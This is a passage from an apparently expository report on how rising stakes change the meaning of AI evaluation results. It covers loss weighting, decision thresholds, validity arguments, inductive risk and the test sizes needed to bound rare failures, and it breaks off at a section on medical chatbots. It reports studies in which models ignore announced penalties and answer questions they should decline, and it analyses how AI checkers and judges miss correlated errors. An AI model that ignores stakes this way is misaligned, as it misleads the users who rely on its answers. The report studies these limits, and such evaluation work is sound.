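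Much of that gap has little to do with how serious the errors were. Sol answered many questions that it should have declined, so over both halves it was right 69% of the time and Gemini 77%. Gemini would have been ahead even if every error had counted equally. A comparison of two Gemini models is better evidence that the weighting matters. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 79% of all the questions, slightly more than 3.6 Flash, but its utility score was slightly lower (0.813 against 0.823). The weighting did therefore change the order of real models, but by less than the headline comparison suggests. The weights are also rough. When 25 people judged a sample of 1,500 questions in the same way, their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the AI judges' ranking.

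### When to act on a probability

Higher stakes can also change what a user should do with the same output. Suppose a system estimates the probability p that a patient has an infection, and a clinic treats everyone whose p is above some threshold. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the clinic should treat when p is above 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the expected harm is 99p from not treating and 1 − p from treating, so the clinic should treat when p is above 0.01.

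An earlier accuracy test may show very little about how the system performs at this new threshold. Suppose the system gives each of 1,000 patients a 2% chance of infection, but only two are infected. With a threshold of 0.5, the clinic treats none of them, so the inflated estimate makes no difference. With a threshold of 0.01, the clinic treats them all, and the false alarms do 998 units of harm, whereas treating nobody would have done only 198, from the two misses. The earlier test didn't penalize the system for confusing 0.2% with 2%, which is now the distinction that matters most.

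Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, derive the threshold in the same way, from how bad each kind of error is. They point out that a system's probabilities don't need to be accurate everywhere, as long as the estimate and the true risk are on the same side of the threshold. This makes testing easier if the clinic knows in advance how bad each kind of error is. But a system that passes such a test can still be unreliable at the threshold another clinic needs.

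Chat assistants seldom state a probability, but they face a similar choice between answering and saying they don't know. Lei and colleagues derive the best rule for this choice. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −L and a refusal scores −C, the assistant should answer when its chance of being right is at least (L − C)/(1 + L). When C is 2, it should be at least 50% sure if L is 5, and at least 99% sure if L is 300.

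AI models may not become more cautious when they are told that mistakes have worse consequences. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models by announcing a penalty for wrong answers and allowing them to abstain. The models still answered almost every question, even when the penalty was so high that they should have declined most of them. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise describes leading models as "effectively penalty-blind", though training with a particular penalty did make models more cautious. However, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which some leading models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not by the right amount.

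Asking a model to think about the risk doesn't reliably fix this either. Lei and colleagues told four models to weigh the potential harm before answering, and three of them did worse than they did with a simple hint about refusing. All of these results come from test questions with artificial penalties, and a model might respond differently to a frightened parent. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that an assistant will answer more carefully as the stakes rise, even when it has information about the stakes, which it often doesn't.

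### Operating conditions and cost curves

Researchers who work on classifiers (systems that sort cases into classes) have dealt for decades with changes in how serious errors are. They call the circumstances of use the operating condition, which *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) defines by how serious each kind of error is and how common each class is.

For example, two screening tools might be tested on the same 1,000 people, 100 of whom are infected. The strict tool misses 20% of infections and raises a false alarm for 2% of healthy people, which makes 20 misses and 18 false alarms. The sensitive tool misses 5% and raises a false alarm for 15%, which makes 5 misses and 135 false alarms. If all errors count equally, the strict tool is far better, with 38 errors against 140. If a miss counts as much as 20 false alarms, the sensitive tool is better, with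 a weighted total of 235 against 418. The two tools are tied when a miss counts 7.8 times as much as a false alarm.

A cost curve shows this comparison for every operating condition at once. Robert Holte, who developed the method with Chris Drummond, explains in *Elaboration on Two Points* that the idea is to plot a classifier's expected cost against the things nobody knows yet. The horizontal axis combines the two unknowns into one number,

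PC = p·c / (p·c + 1 − p),

where p is the share of people infected and c is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. The vertical axis is the expected cost, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each tool is a straight line,

cost = (miss rate) × PC + (false-alarm rate) × (1 − PC).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the clinic is at PC = 0.10, where the strict screening tool's line is lower than the sensitive tool's. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the clinic moves to PC = 0.69, past the point where the lines cross at 0.46, and the sensitive tool's line is lower.

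In the formula, making misses 20 times as harmful moves the clinic exactly as far along the axis as a twentyfold rise in the odds of infection, so it has the same effect on which tool the staff should use. The staff would notice an epidemic on that scale within days, because the patients and their symptoms would change, but a rise in the harm from misses would not show up in the patient data.

Some conclusions hold at every operating condition. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that if one tool can match or beat another's miss rate at every false-alarm rate, its best achievable cost is never higher than the other's. A user can then choose between the two without knowing the costs of misses and false alarms, but would still need those costs to decide whether to use either. Cost curves also treat all misses as equally bad, so they can't represent model B's mix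 of trivial and severe errors.

How people use a system's output can matter as much as the costs of its errors. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare two models over an even spread of cost ratios. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the first has an expected loss of 0.51 and the second 0.375. If users instead flag a share of cases that depends on the costs, starting with the highest scores, the losses are 0.188 and 0.248, so the first model does better. It ranks cases well but estimates their probabilities poorly. Testing the models alone can't settle which is better, because the loss also depends on the rule people use to act on the output.

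### The same advice for different people

With personal advice, the harm an error does often depends on who is asking, so the same answer to the same question can harm one person and not another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues tried to measure how much a safety rating changes when the rater knows about the user.

They used Reddit posts to create 48 questions about health and personal finance, without any personal details, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals with experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. OpenAI's o3 model then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for a particular client. The ranges below cover the three models' average ratings.

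| What the rater knew | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 5.0–5.1 | 4.6–5.0 |
| User of low vulnerability | 5.1–5.4 | 5.4–5.8 |
| User of medium vulnerability | 4.0–4.5 | 4.4–4.9 |
| User of high vulnerability | 2.8–3.0 | 2.9–3.2 |

The rater judged the advice safe when it had no user profile, but rated the same text "somewhat unsafe", about two points lower, for highly vulnerable users. In one example from the study, a user asks how to get in shape for a big event. The answer suggests losing at most one to two pounds a week, the same target Tessa gave Sharon Maxwell. That pace is sensible for a healthy 27-year-old runner but dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

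The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against those of human experts, and they say that the exact numbers depend on the rater and its instructions. A rater given details of someone's debts and loneliness may also mark down answers that don't mention them, even if the advice is harmless. The professionals also wrote the high-vulnerability profiles to combine several risks, so we can't tell from the results how common such users are.

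The right answer changes here along with the stakes, because a good adviser who knew about the anorexia would give different advice. But the text of the question stays the same, so a company that tests its assistant on text alone can't detect the change. If more vulnerable people start using the assistant and ask the same questions as everyone else, the test results stay the same while the harm goes up.

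### From a test score to a decision

Specialists in educational testing faced a similar problem long before AI. A school may give a test to find out which children need help with reading, and later use the scores to decide who gets a scholarship. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, two leading theorists of testing, therefore held that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of the scores, not to the test itself. Kane proposed making a validity argument, which sets out each step in the reasoning from score to decision and asks for evidence for it. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, and Freiesleben and Zezulka apply his approach to AI.

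For the mushroom app, the chain might look like this:

| Link | Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The app would name 95% of further photographs like those in the test | A fresh sample of such photographs |
| Ability | It recognises the species and not the usual background | Photographs with the backgrounds swapped |
| New task | It can separate edible mushrooms from poisonous ones | A test on edible species and their poisonous lookalikes |
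| New setting | It also works for foragers in another country | Photographs that foragers took there |
| Human use | Foragers check the app's answer before they eat | Observation of what foragers do |
| Consequence | The remaining poisonings are few enough to accept | Records of harm, and a decision about how much is acceptable |

A change of stakes most directly affects the last link, the decision based on the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following Kane, require the rule for acting on the score to reflect the value of the outcomes, treat groups fairly and have no harmful side effects on the wider system. When errors become more harmful, the old rule may no longer reflect the value of the outcomes, even if the evidence for every earlier link is as good as ever.

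Stakes also enter at the start of the chain, where they are easier to overlook. The score already contains a loss function, which sets how much each error counts, and this one counts calling a death cap edible as no worse than confusing two harmless species. So the measurement is not neutral even before the last link adds the consequences of errors.

Higher stakes also call for stronger evidence at each link. Reynolds gives a hypothetical example of a law firm that will use an AI drafting tool if no more than 3% of the finished memos contain a serious defect. In a trial, the firm finds one defective memo in 200, so it can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2.35%, which meets its standard. If the firm took on cases where it could tolerate only 1%, the same trial would no longer support using the tool, even though neither the tool nor the trial results had changed. Reynolds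 also has the firm treat some errors, such as a citation that leads nowhere, as unacceptable no matter how many good memos the tool produces, a rule that an average loss can't express.

Few AI evaluations have evidence for every inference in the chain. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading AI agents, is unusual in acknowledging this. It lists four of Kane's inferences (scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision) and states that its evidence covers only parts of scoring and generalisation.

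Reynolds's main argument is that good evidence for each link in a chain may not be enough to support the whole chain, sometimes because the evidence leaves a gap between the links. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research tool. These findings don't show that the finished memos are reliable, because neither study measured how often the tool fails to find the most important case. If it failed on 20% of requests, a fifth of the memos would be defective even though both findings were true.

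In other cases the links do meet and the conclusion is still wrong. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether its draft has a defect and Z whether the final version has one after a lawyer's review. The chance of a final defect is

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) · P(D | B),

where the sum runs over drafts with and without a defect. Most studies of review measure P(Z | D), the chance that a defect survives, averaged over all systems. Putting that average into the formula is safe only if reviewers catch the defects of strong and weak systems equally well.

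Suppose that a weak system produces 90 defective drafts in 1,000 and a strong one produces 10, and that reviewers catch 90 of these 100. If they catch 90% of each system's defective drafts, they miss 9 from the weak system and 1 from the strong one. But if the weak system's errors are obvious and the strong system's are subtle, reviewers could reach the same total by catching 88 from the weak system and 2 from the strong one. They would then miss 2 from the weak system and 8 from the strong one. This matters a great deal when stakes rise, because people usually cite human review as the reason an AI system's errors won't do serious harm.

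An organisation can avoid the long chain by testing what it cares about directly. The law firm can sample its own requests and check the finished memos, so it no longer needs the benchmark to predict anything. Reynolds calls this "replacement" and points out that it doesn't confirm the benchmark. A firm that has tried only one system can't tell whether a higher benchmark score would have meant fewer defects.

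### Do stakes ever change alone?

People often ask questions differently when they have more to lose. Someone worried about a lump, for instance, will probably mention their age. Users also choose what to ask based on how much they trust the assistant. On this view, the stakes rarely change while the inputs stay the same, and companies should concentrate on changes in the inputs, which they can at least measure.

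In many real cases, as the objection says, the questions change along with the consequences of errors. This helps with monitoring, because a company can detect a change in the questions. But it also means the old test is out of date in two ways. A statistician could correct perfectly for the new mix of questions, by giving more weight to the test cases that resemble them, and would still get the wrong loss if every error counted as 1.

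More careful questions could also lead to safer answers, which might make up for the higher stakes. Kempermann and colleagues examined this in a second study. They asked regular AI users which personal details they would include when seeking advice, asked professionals which details mattered most for safety, and added one, three or five of these details to each question. The two groups' top five details overlapped heavily, with an average of 4.5 in common for health and 3.75 for finance.

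Advice for the most vulnerable users became safer as they disclosed more, with ratings rising from about 3 to almost 4. But a rater who saw the full profile still scored the advice about one point lower than a rater who didn't, so disclosing more seems to help, but not enough. The study may overstate the benefit, because people don't always share what they say they would. It may also understate it, because each user asked only one question and the assistant could not ask follow-up questions or remember earlier conversations.

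In some uses, the inputs cannot reflect the stakes. A spam filter receives the same emails after a firm stops checking its junk folder, and a hospital's scans look the same after it stops having a second person read them. Cases where only the stakes change are probably most common in settings like these, where the inputs come from an instrument or an automated process rather than a person who knows what is at risk. There is little direct evidence on how common they are.

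### Re-scoring old results

If the testers kept a record of each case, they can often reuse an old test after the stakes change. They assign new losses to the recorded errors and recompute the average, without rerunning the system. Suppose model B's record covers 10,000 cases, with 90 trivial errors and 10 severe ones. If a trivial error has a loss of 1 and a severe error now has a loss of 1,000, the average loss is (90 + 10 × 1,000) / 10,000 = 1.009.

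Lei and colleagues did something similar with their 20 models, keeping every answer fixed while varying the penalty for a needless refusal from 0 to 64. The ranking barely changed between 0.5 and 4, began to change noticeably at 8 and was substantially different at 16 and above. An organisation that is unsure what penalty fits its own use could also test a range of values. If the same model ranks first at every plausible value, the uncertainty doesn't affect the choice.

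Freiesleben and Zezulka report that image classifiers mostly keep their order when researchers switch between the standard ways of scoring ImageNet, a well-known set of labelled photographs. Those scoring methods differ in which answers they count as right, but none of them counts some errors as worse than others. Under one of them, a classifier shown a miniature schnauzer gets full marks for the five guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan". This stability is therefore weak evidence that a ranking would survive a large change in how much harm errors do.

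Re-scoring is impossible if the testers published only an average. Reynolds discusses a dataset in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In the median comparison, the overall score moved by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average, some up and some down. For someone who cared mostly about a few dangerous questions, the results could have changed a lot without the change showing in the average. Similarly, a clinic can apply a new threshold to stored probabilities, but not to a file that lists only "treat" or "don't treat".

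The old test may also never have recorded the kind of error that now matters. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had specialists rate the possible actions in 100 medical cases, including the harm of leaving each one out. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors in AI advice. A multiple-choice exam doesn't record what a model would have left out of a written answer, so reweighting its results can't reveal those omissions. The NOHARM score gives moderate errors more weight than mild ones, and severe errors the most. A hospital that wants severe errors to count for even more can apply its own weights if it can get the results for each case.

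Changing how heavily each error counts also needs its own justification. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Reynolds argues that a reader who applies their own values to someone else's results is putting those results to a new use, which the original evidence doesn't automatically support. For instance, the stored cases may not record who was asking, and Kempermann and colleagues' ratings suggest that this can matter more than which of three leading models gave the answer.

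Even a complete record may contain too few severe errors to estimate the loss precisely. In model B's re-scored result, 10 cases out of 10,000 account for more than 99% of the loss. Another sample of the same size could easily have contained 5 or 15, which would put the loss anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.5. Stricter limits make the shortage worse, because more examples are needed when the true error rate is closer to the limit. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many examples it takes to have an 80% chance of certifying that a system's error rate is below 10%, when the system must pass separately for each of 50 groups of cases. Each group needs 450 examples if the true rate is 5%, and 13,407 if it is 9%.

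## How much testing does a consequential use need?

Ten severe errors in 10,000 cases gave only a rough estimate of model B's loss, and most tests of AI systems are much smaller. The number of cases needed depends on how bad it would be to draw the wrong conclusion from them. It is practical to test for harms that happen once in a hundred uses, but harms that happen once in a hundred thousand require far more cases than most tests include.

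### Inductive risk

No amount of evidence makes a general claim certain, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is good enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. We need much more confidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", a term that Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, traces to Carl Hempel.

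The main reply came from Jeffrey (1956), who argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses at all. He thought they should report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do about it. His example was a batch of polio vaccine whose sample had tested free of active virus. That evidence might be enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but not children, and a scientist can't tell from the claim "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" which use someone is planning.

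Rudner anticipated this reply and answered that a scientist who reports a probability is accepting another hypothesis, that the probability has that value. This isn't very convincing, because the scientist can hedge the second claim too. Douglas has a better answer. Scientists make choices long before they report anything, such as which method to trust and how to classify an unclear observation, and readers of the final probability can't see or undo those choices. She also points out that people act on what scientists affirm, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable results of being wrong. The dispute continues, with Steele arguing in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that the form in which advisers have to communicate their results makes value judgements unavoidable, and Hatchwell defending Jeffrey's position in *Individual values and inductive risk*.

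For AI testing, both sides are partly right. Jeffrey's advice suits the tester of a general-purpose assistant, who can't know what each user will rely on it for. Given a report of "no severe errors in 300 cases", a quiz app's developer and a clinic can reach different decisions, whereas a report of "passed" already includes someone's decision for a particular use. But Douglas's point applies even to the count, because someone had to decide whether a vague answer about chest pain was a severe error, and a stricter marker would have counted more.

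### The rule of three

Suppose a system passes every one of n tests. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. If a system passes 300 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 100. Reaching the same confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 tests without a failure.

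The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of 3/n or more would get through n tests without a failure at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate is 95% likely to be lower, because that also depends on which rates were plausible before the test. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. Reynolds's law firm found one defective memo in 200, which gave its figure of 2.35%.

Current tests fall well short of these numbers for rare harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) looks at eight widely used test sets, the largest of which has 2,100 questions. A system that fails once in 100 uses has only a 0.5% chance of getting through a well-known set of 520 prompts without failing. That chance rises to 59% for a system that fails once in 1,000 uses, and to 95% for one that fails once in 10,000.

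### From the cost of a mistake to the number of tests

The rule of three uses 95% confidence whatever the test is for, the habit Rudner objected to. Kaur's method makes the required confidence depend on the stakes. She developed it for red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, but the algebra works for any pass-or-fail test.

The calculation compares two hypotheses. Either the system is unsafe, with failure rate u, or it is acceptable, with a lower rate s. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is the chance of getting it from an unsafe system divided by the chance of getting it from an acceptable one:

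Λ = [(1 − u) / (1 − s)]ⁿ

If the ratio Λ were 1, the result would be no evidence at all. With 520 tests, u = 1 in 1,000 and s = 1 in 2,000, Λ is 0.77, so a run with no failures should hardly change anyone's mind.

Next comes the cost of a mistake. The loss ratio, L, is the cost of deploying an unsafe system divided by the cost of needlessly holding back an acceptable one. Deploying makes sense when the odds that the system is unsafe are at most 1/L. Those odds are the odds before the test, O, multiplied by Λ, so the clean run has to satisfy

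Λ ≤ 1 / (L · O).

Solving for n gives the number of clean tests needed:

n ≥ ln(L · O) / ln[(1 − s) / (1 − u)] ≈ ln(L · O) / (u − s)

The table assumes even odds before the test and an acceptable rate half the unsafe rate. The last row extends Kaur's figures with the same formula.

| Clean tests needed | Unsafe rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three, 95% confidence | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
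| Loss ratio 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Loss ratio 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| Loss ratio 1,000 | 1,372 | 13,806 | 138,145 |

The stakes affect the number of tests, n, through the loss ratio (how many times worse it is to deploy a bad system than to delay a good one) and the rate that people will tolerate. The tolerable rate matters far more. Lowering it tenfold raises n tenfold, while raising the loss ratio tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, raises n by only half, because n depends on the ratio's logarithm.

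The increases in testing for a stricter error limit and a higher loss ratio shouldn't simply be multiplied together. Suppose each error becomes ten times as harmful and a clinic responds by tolerating a tenth as many. A system at the new limit does the same expected harm as a system at the old limit did, so the clinic has no reason to raise the loss ratio as well. It needs about ten times as many tests, rather than fifteen times as many. The loss ratio should rise separately if, for example, the clinic could no longer withdraw the system quickly after finding a problem.

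The odds before the test are a matter of judgement, and they can be generous. With an unsafe rate of 1 in 100 and a loss ratio of 100, someone who starts out undecided about whether the system is acceptable needs 915 clean tests, while someone who starts out 90% sure that it is needs 478. A company that has just built a product will often start out that confident.

Other industries have tolerable rates of failure or death to put into such a formula. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that US aviation allows failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The paper found no comparable limits at AI companies. It recommends setting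 some, but advises against basing decisions on them alone while estimates of AI risk are so unreliable.

### A check against older statistics

The first column of Kaur's table counts a failure rate of 1 in 200 as acceptable, but a system with that rate has only about a 1% chance of passing 915 tests without a failure. An unsafe system's chance is about 0.01%. A clean run is such good evidence because the acceptable system is about 100 times more likely to produce one. The table therefore shows how strong the evidence from a clean run would be, but it isn't a practical plan for testing a system that is only just good enough.

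Engineers deal with this by allowing some failures and setting two risks in advance. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli call them the producer's risk (rejecting a good system) and the consumer's risk (accepting a bad one). To distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 200 from 1 in 100 with both risks at 5%, a tester needs a little over 3,100 cases and can allow about 22 failures. That is about ten times as many cases as the rule of three requires, and the extra cases mostly reduce the producer's risk. A hospital that cares only about its patients can use the shorter test, but it will reject many systems that were good enough.

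An even older formula provides a check on the logarithm. If every success rate is equally plausible before testing, the expected chance of another success after n successes in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2). *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) applies this formula to successive software projects, but it works equally well for successive test cases. The chance that the next case fails is 1/(n + 2). If a failure does C times as much harm as a success does good, the expected harm from the next use is no greater than the benefit of one success only when n is at least C − 2. An error 100 times as large as the benefit therefore requires 98 tests without a failure, and one 100,000 times as large requires 99,998.

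Here the number of tests grows in direct proportion to the harm an error would cause. In Kaur's method it grows only logarithmically, because that method allows just two possible failure rates, both fixed in advance. When the true rate could be anything, a run of tests without failures has to shift the whole range of likely rates downward, and higher stakes require a larger shift. The two methods agree if the tolerable rate falls as errors become more harmful. Someone who raises the loss ratio but leaves the tolerable rate unchanged will do too little testing.

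### The precedent in safety-critical software

Engineers reached these limits decades ago with the software that flies aircraft and shuts down reactors. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a flight system required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

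According to Littlewood and Strigini, an observer with no prior opinion should give a program that has run for t hours without failing an even chance of running for another t hours. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds of a billion more.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't get around this. In test data from a command-and-control system, the average time between failures grew about 3.6-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the total running time grew almost twelvefold. The common faults showed up early, and the rare ones that remained took longer to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the program again for a long time. This last problem is worse for AI assistants, because an update can change the answers to questions unrelated to the reason for the update.

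Regulators have dealt with the gap in different ways. UK guidelines for nuclear power told engineers to assume that safety-critical software could never do better than one failure in 10,000 demands, and to add separate safety mechanisms if they needed higher reliability. Civil aviation's certification guidelines dropped numerical targets for software errors and relied on good working practices. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that an international safety standard, IEC 61508, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but also acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to show that way.

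AI assistants are easier to test than flight controls in one respect, because a developer can run 300,000 questions in parallel in a short time. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that cheap computing had already made much longer tests feasible for other software. The doubt is then whether the testers would recognise a failure.

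Judging the answers is the most expensive part of testing an assistant that gives medical or legal advice. If a specialist needs five minutes per answer, 300,000 answers take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. An AI judge is much faster. If it wrongly flags 1 good answer in 1,000, it produces about 300 false alarms, which people can check by hand. Missed errors are a bigger problem. If the judge misses half of the severe errors, then a test that finds none can only support an upper limit on the failure rate twice as high as it would with a judge that caught them all. To estimate how many errors the judge misses, specialists have to check a large sample of the answers it passed.

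### Are there shortcuts?

Under Kaur's formula, a use needs fewer tests when safe and unsafe systems behave more differently under test. She gives the hypothetical case of a testing procedure that exposes 90% of unsafe systems and raises a problem with only 10% of acceptable ones. A single clean result from it provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts when the unsafe rate is 1 in 1,000, and three independent clean results would satisfy a loss ratio of 100. But this calculation requires knowing both percentages, and testers can estimate the 90% only by trying the procedure on systems known to have the fault. Kaur finds that developers almost never report doing this.

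Targeted testing works best for faults that somebody has already thought of. If the worry is that an assistant ignores kidney disease when it suggests a dose, a few dozen well-chosen cases may be enough to find out. They reveal little about faults nobody anticipated, for which a large sample of realistic cases is still the only direct evidence.

Extrapolation is more dangerous. Testers might measure frequent failures and project the trend to rare ones, or multiply the error rates of two safeguards, assuming that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe three programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours and run side by side, with a vote to catch mistakes. If their failures were independent, the system would fail only about three times in 100 million hours. Suppose instead that two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure,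 and the testers would believe that the system was hundreds of times safer than it was.

In the best-known experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would produce. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so separate programmers tend to fail on the same ones. A company that has one AI model check another's answers should expect shared failures too. If each model is wrong once in 1,000 times and their errors are independent, one answer in a million will contain an undetected error. If the checker instead misses a tenth of the first model's errors, the figure is one in 10,000.

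Evidence other than testing helps, but probably not by orders of magnitude. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of a program, which may not match the world it runs in, and nobody has a formal description of a good answer to a question about chest pain. A developer's track record is weak evidence because it covers few releases. After eight releases without a serious fault, the ninth still has a 1 in 10 chance of having one, by the formula above. Engineers can load a bridge beyond anything it will carry and infer that it will hold lighter traffic, but software has no such scale of stress, so an assistant that handles a difficult diagnosis may still get a simple one wrong. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining all these kinds of evidence justifies more confidence than any one of them alone, but not as much as aircraft need.

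Under EU law, the testing that regulators demand of AI developers must be proportionate, meaning that its burden can't clearly outweigh what it reveals. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, found no settled method for judging this. They suggest starting with tests that need few resources and moving to demanding ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. They had in mind dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws, where it is reassuring when a model fails an easy test. But for someone who wants to rely on an assistant, failing an easy test is a good reason to stop, and passing one shows only that the harder tests are worth running.

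### Is a long record of ordinary use a test?

Many people would say that everyday use has already been the best test, because if assistants often gave dangerous advice, we would know by now. By January 2026, more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about healthcare, which is over 130 times the 300,000 tests needed to bound the failure rate at 1 in 100,000.

Records like this can be excellent evidence. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell system's telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. No trial before installation could have shown that level of reliability. A large outage interrupted the record in January 1990, but it had been convincing because the switches did the same job everywhere and people noticed when they stopped. Similarly, an AI assistant's record transfers to a new use when the model is the same, the questions are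 of the same kind, and somebody would have noticed the errors.

The last condition is the hardest to meet when the stakes change. When the mushroom app only captioned photographs, a wrong name did no harm, so hardly anyone had a reason to check it or complain. Ten million captions without a complaint are therefore almost no evidence of how often the app confuses a death cap with something edible. If the company had checked a random sample of those captions against expert identifications, that record of errors would transfer very well to the new use, because the inputs are the same.

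Even when errors harm people, the company may never hear about most of the harm. Someone who puts off seeing a doctor and gets worse may not connect this with a chat from two months earlier. If only a share r of failures is reported, n uses without a report put the failure rate below about 3/(r · n) instead of 3/n. Even if NEDA's count of 5,200 Tessa users without a complaint is accurate, we can conclude that the rate of harmful advice was below about 1 in 1,700 only if everyone who received such advice would have complained. If only one in a hundred would have, the bound is about 1 in 17.

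A record with many similar questions also contains less evidence than its size suggests. The rule of three assumes independent cases, but thousands of people ask an assistant nearly the same thing, and the assistant tends to get all of those questions right or all of them wrong. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group of similar ones and ρ is how strongly results within a group are correlated. In Kaur's example, a test has groups of 25 prompts and a correlation of 0.1, so it provides only as much evidence as 29% of that number of independent prompts. With groups of 1,000 and the same correlation, a million questions would provide as much evidence as about 9,900 independent ones. The formula is only an approximation, and it can't show how the assistant would do on a kind of question that has never come up.

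The new use may be one of those groups. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another. Kaur shows formally that a clean record on one mix of inputs puts no limit on the failure rate for a different mix, unless some assumption links the two. Every failure could lie in cases that the first mix hardly contained. If one in 10,000 past conversations resembled the new use, a billion conversations would contain 100,000 relevant ones. Those could be a very useful test if the company can find them, the model hasn't changed since, and someone learns how the advice turned out.

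## What did earlier tests miss when people began to use chat assistants for medical advice?

Researchers first tested AI models on medicine with exam questions, then with written cases and later with simulated consultations. The models now outperform generalist doctors on many of these tests. But someone at home with a bad headache has no written case to work from, may not know which symptoms matter, and usually has to decide whether to see a doctor rather than identify the disease. When researchers scored the decisions of ordinary people, those given chatbots did no better than others who mostly used search engines and health websites.

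### From exams to simulated consultations

MedQA, the most widely used test of medical knowledge for AI models, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The pass mark is about 60%, and models now get nearly full marks on such exams, according to *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Each question contains every fact the candidate needs, and one of the options is right.

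Tests based on written cases removed the multiple-choice options. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a commentary in Nature Medicine, lists the main comparisons between AI models and doctors. In a 2024 trial, 50 doctors worked through six written cases. They scored 74% for diagnostic reasoning without AI and 76% with GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A 2025 trial on how to manage patients didn't find the same gap. Doctors scored 36% without AI and 43% with GPT-4, and GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it. Still, the first trial was an early sign that a model's own score may not show how well a person will do with it.

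In a simulated consultation, the system has to ask the questions itself. In a test by Google's researchers, trained actors played patients in 159 scenarios. The Google system's first diagnosis was right in 78% of them, compared with 66% for primary care doctors. The doctors had to use text chat, which they weren't used to. The actors had also studied a case beforehand, whereas a real patient has only the symptoms.

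A few newer tests measure harm more directly. On one, NOHARM, the worst of 31 models gave advice that could cause severe harm in 22% of cases. The models' safety scores were only moderately correlated with their scores on tests of medical knowledge, so a hospital can't safely use one score in place of the other.

### Microsoft's diagnostic study

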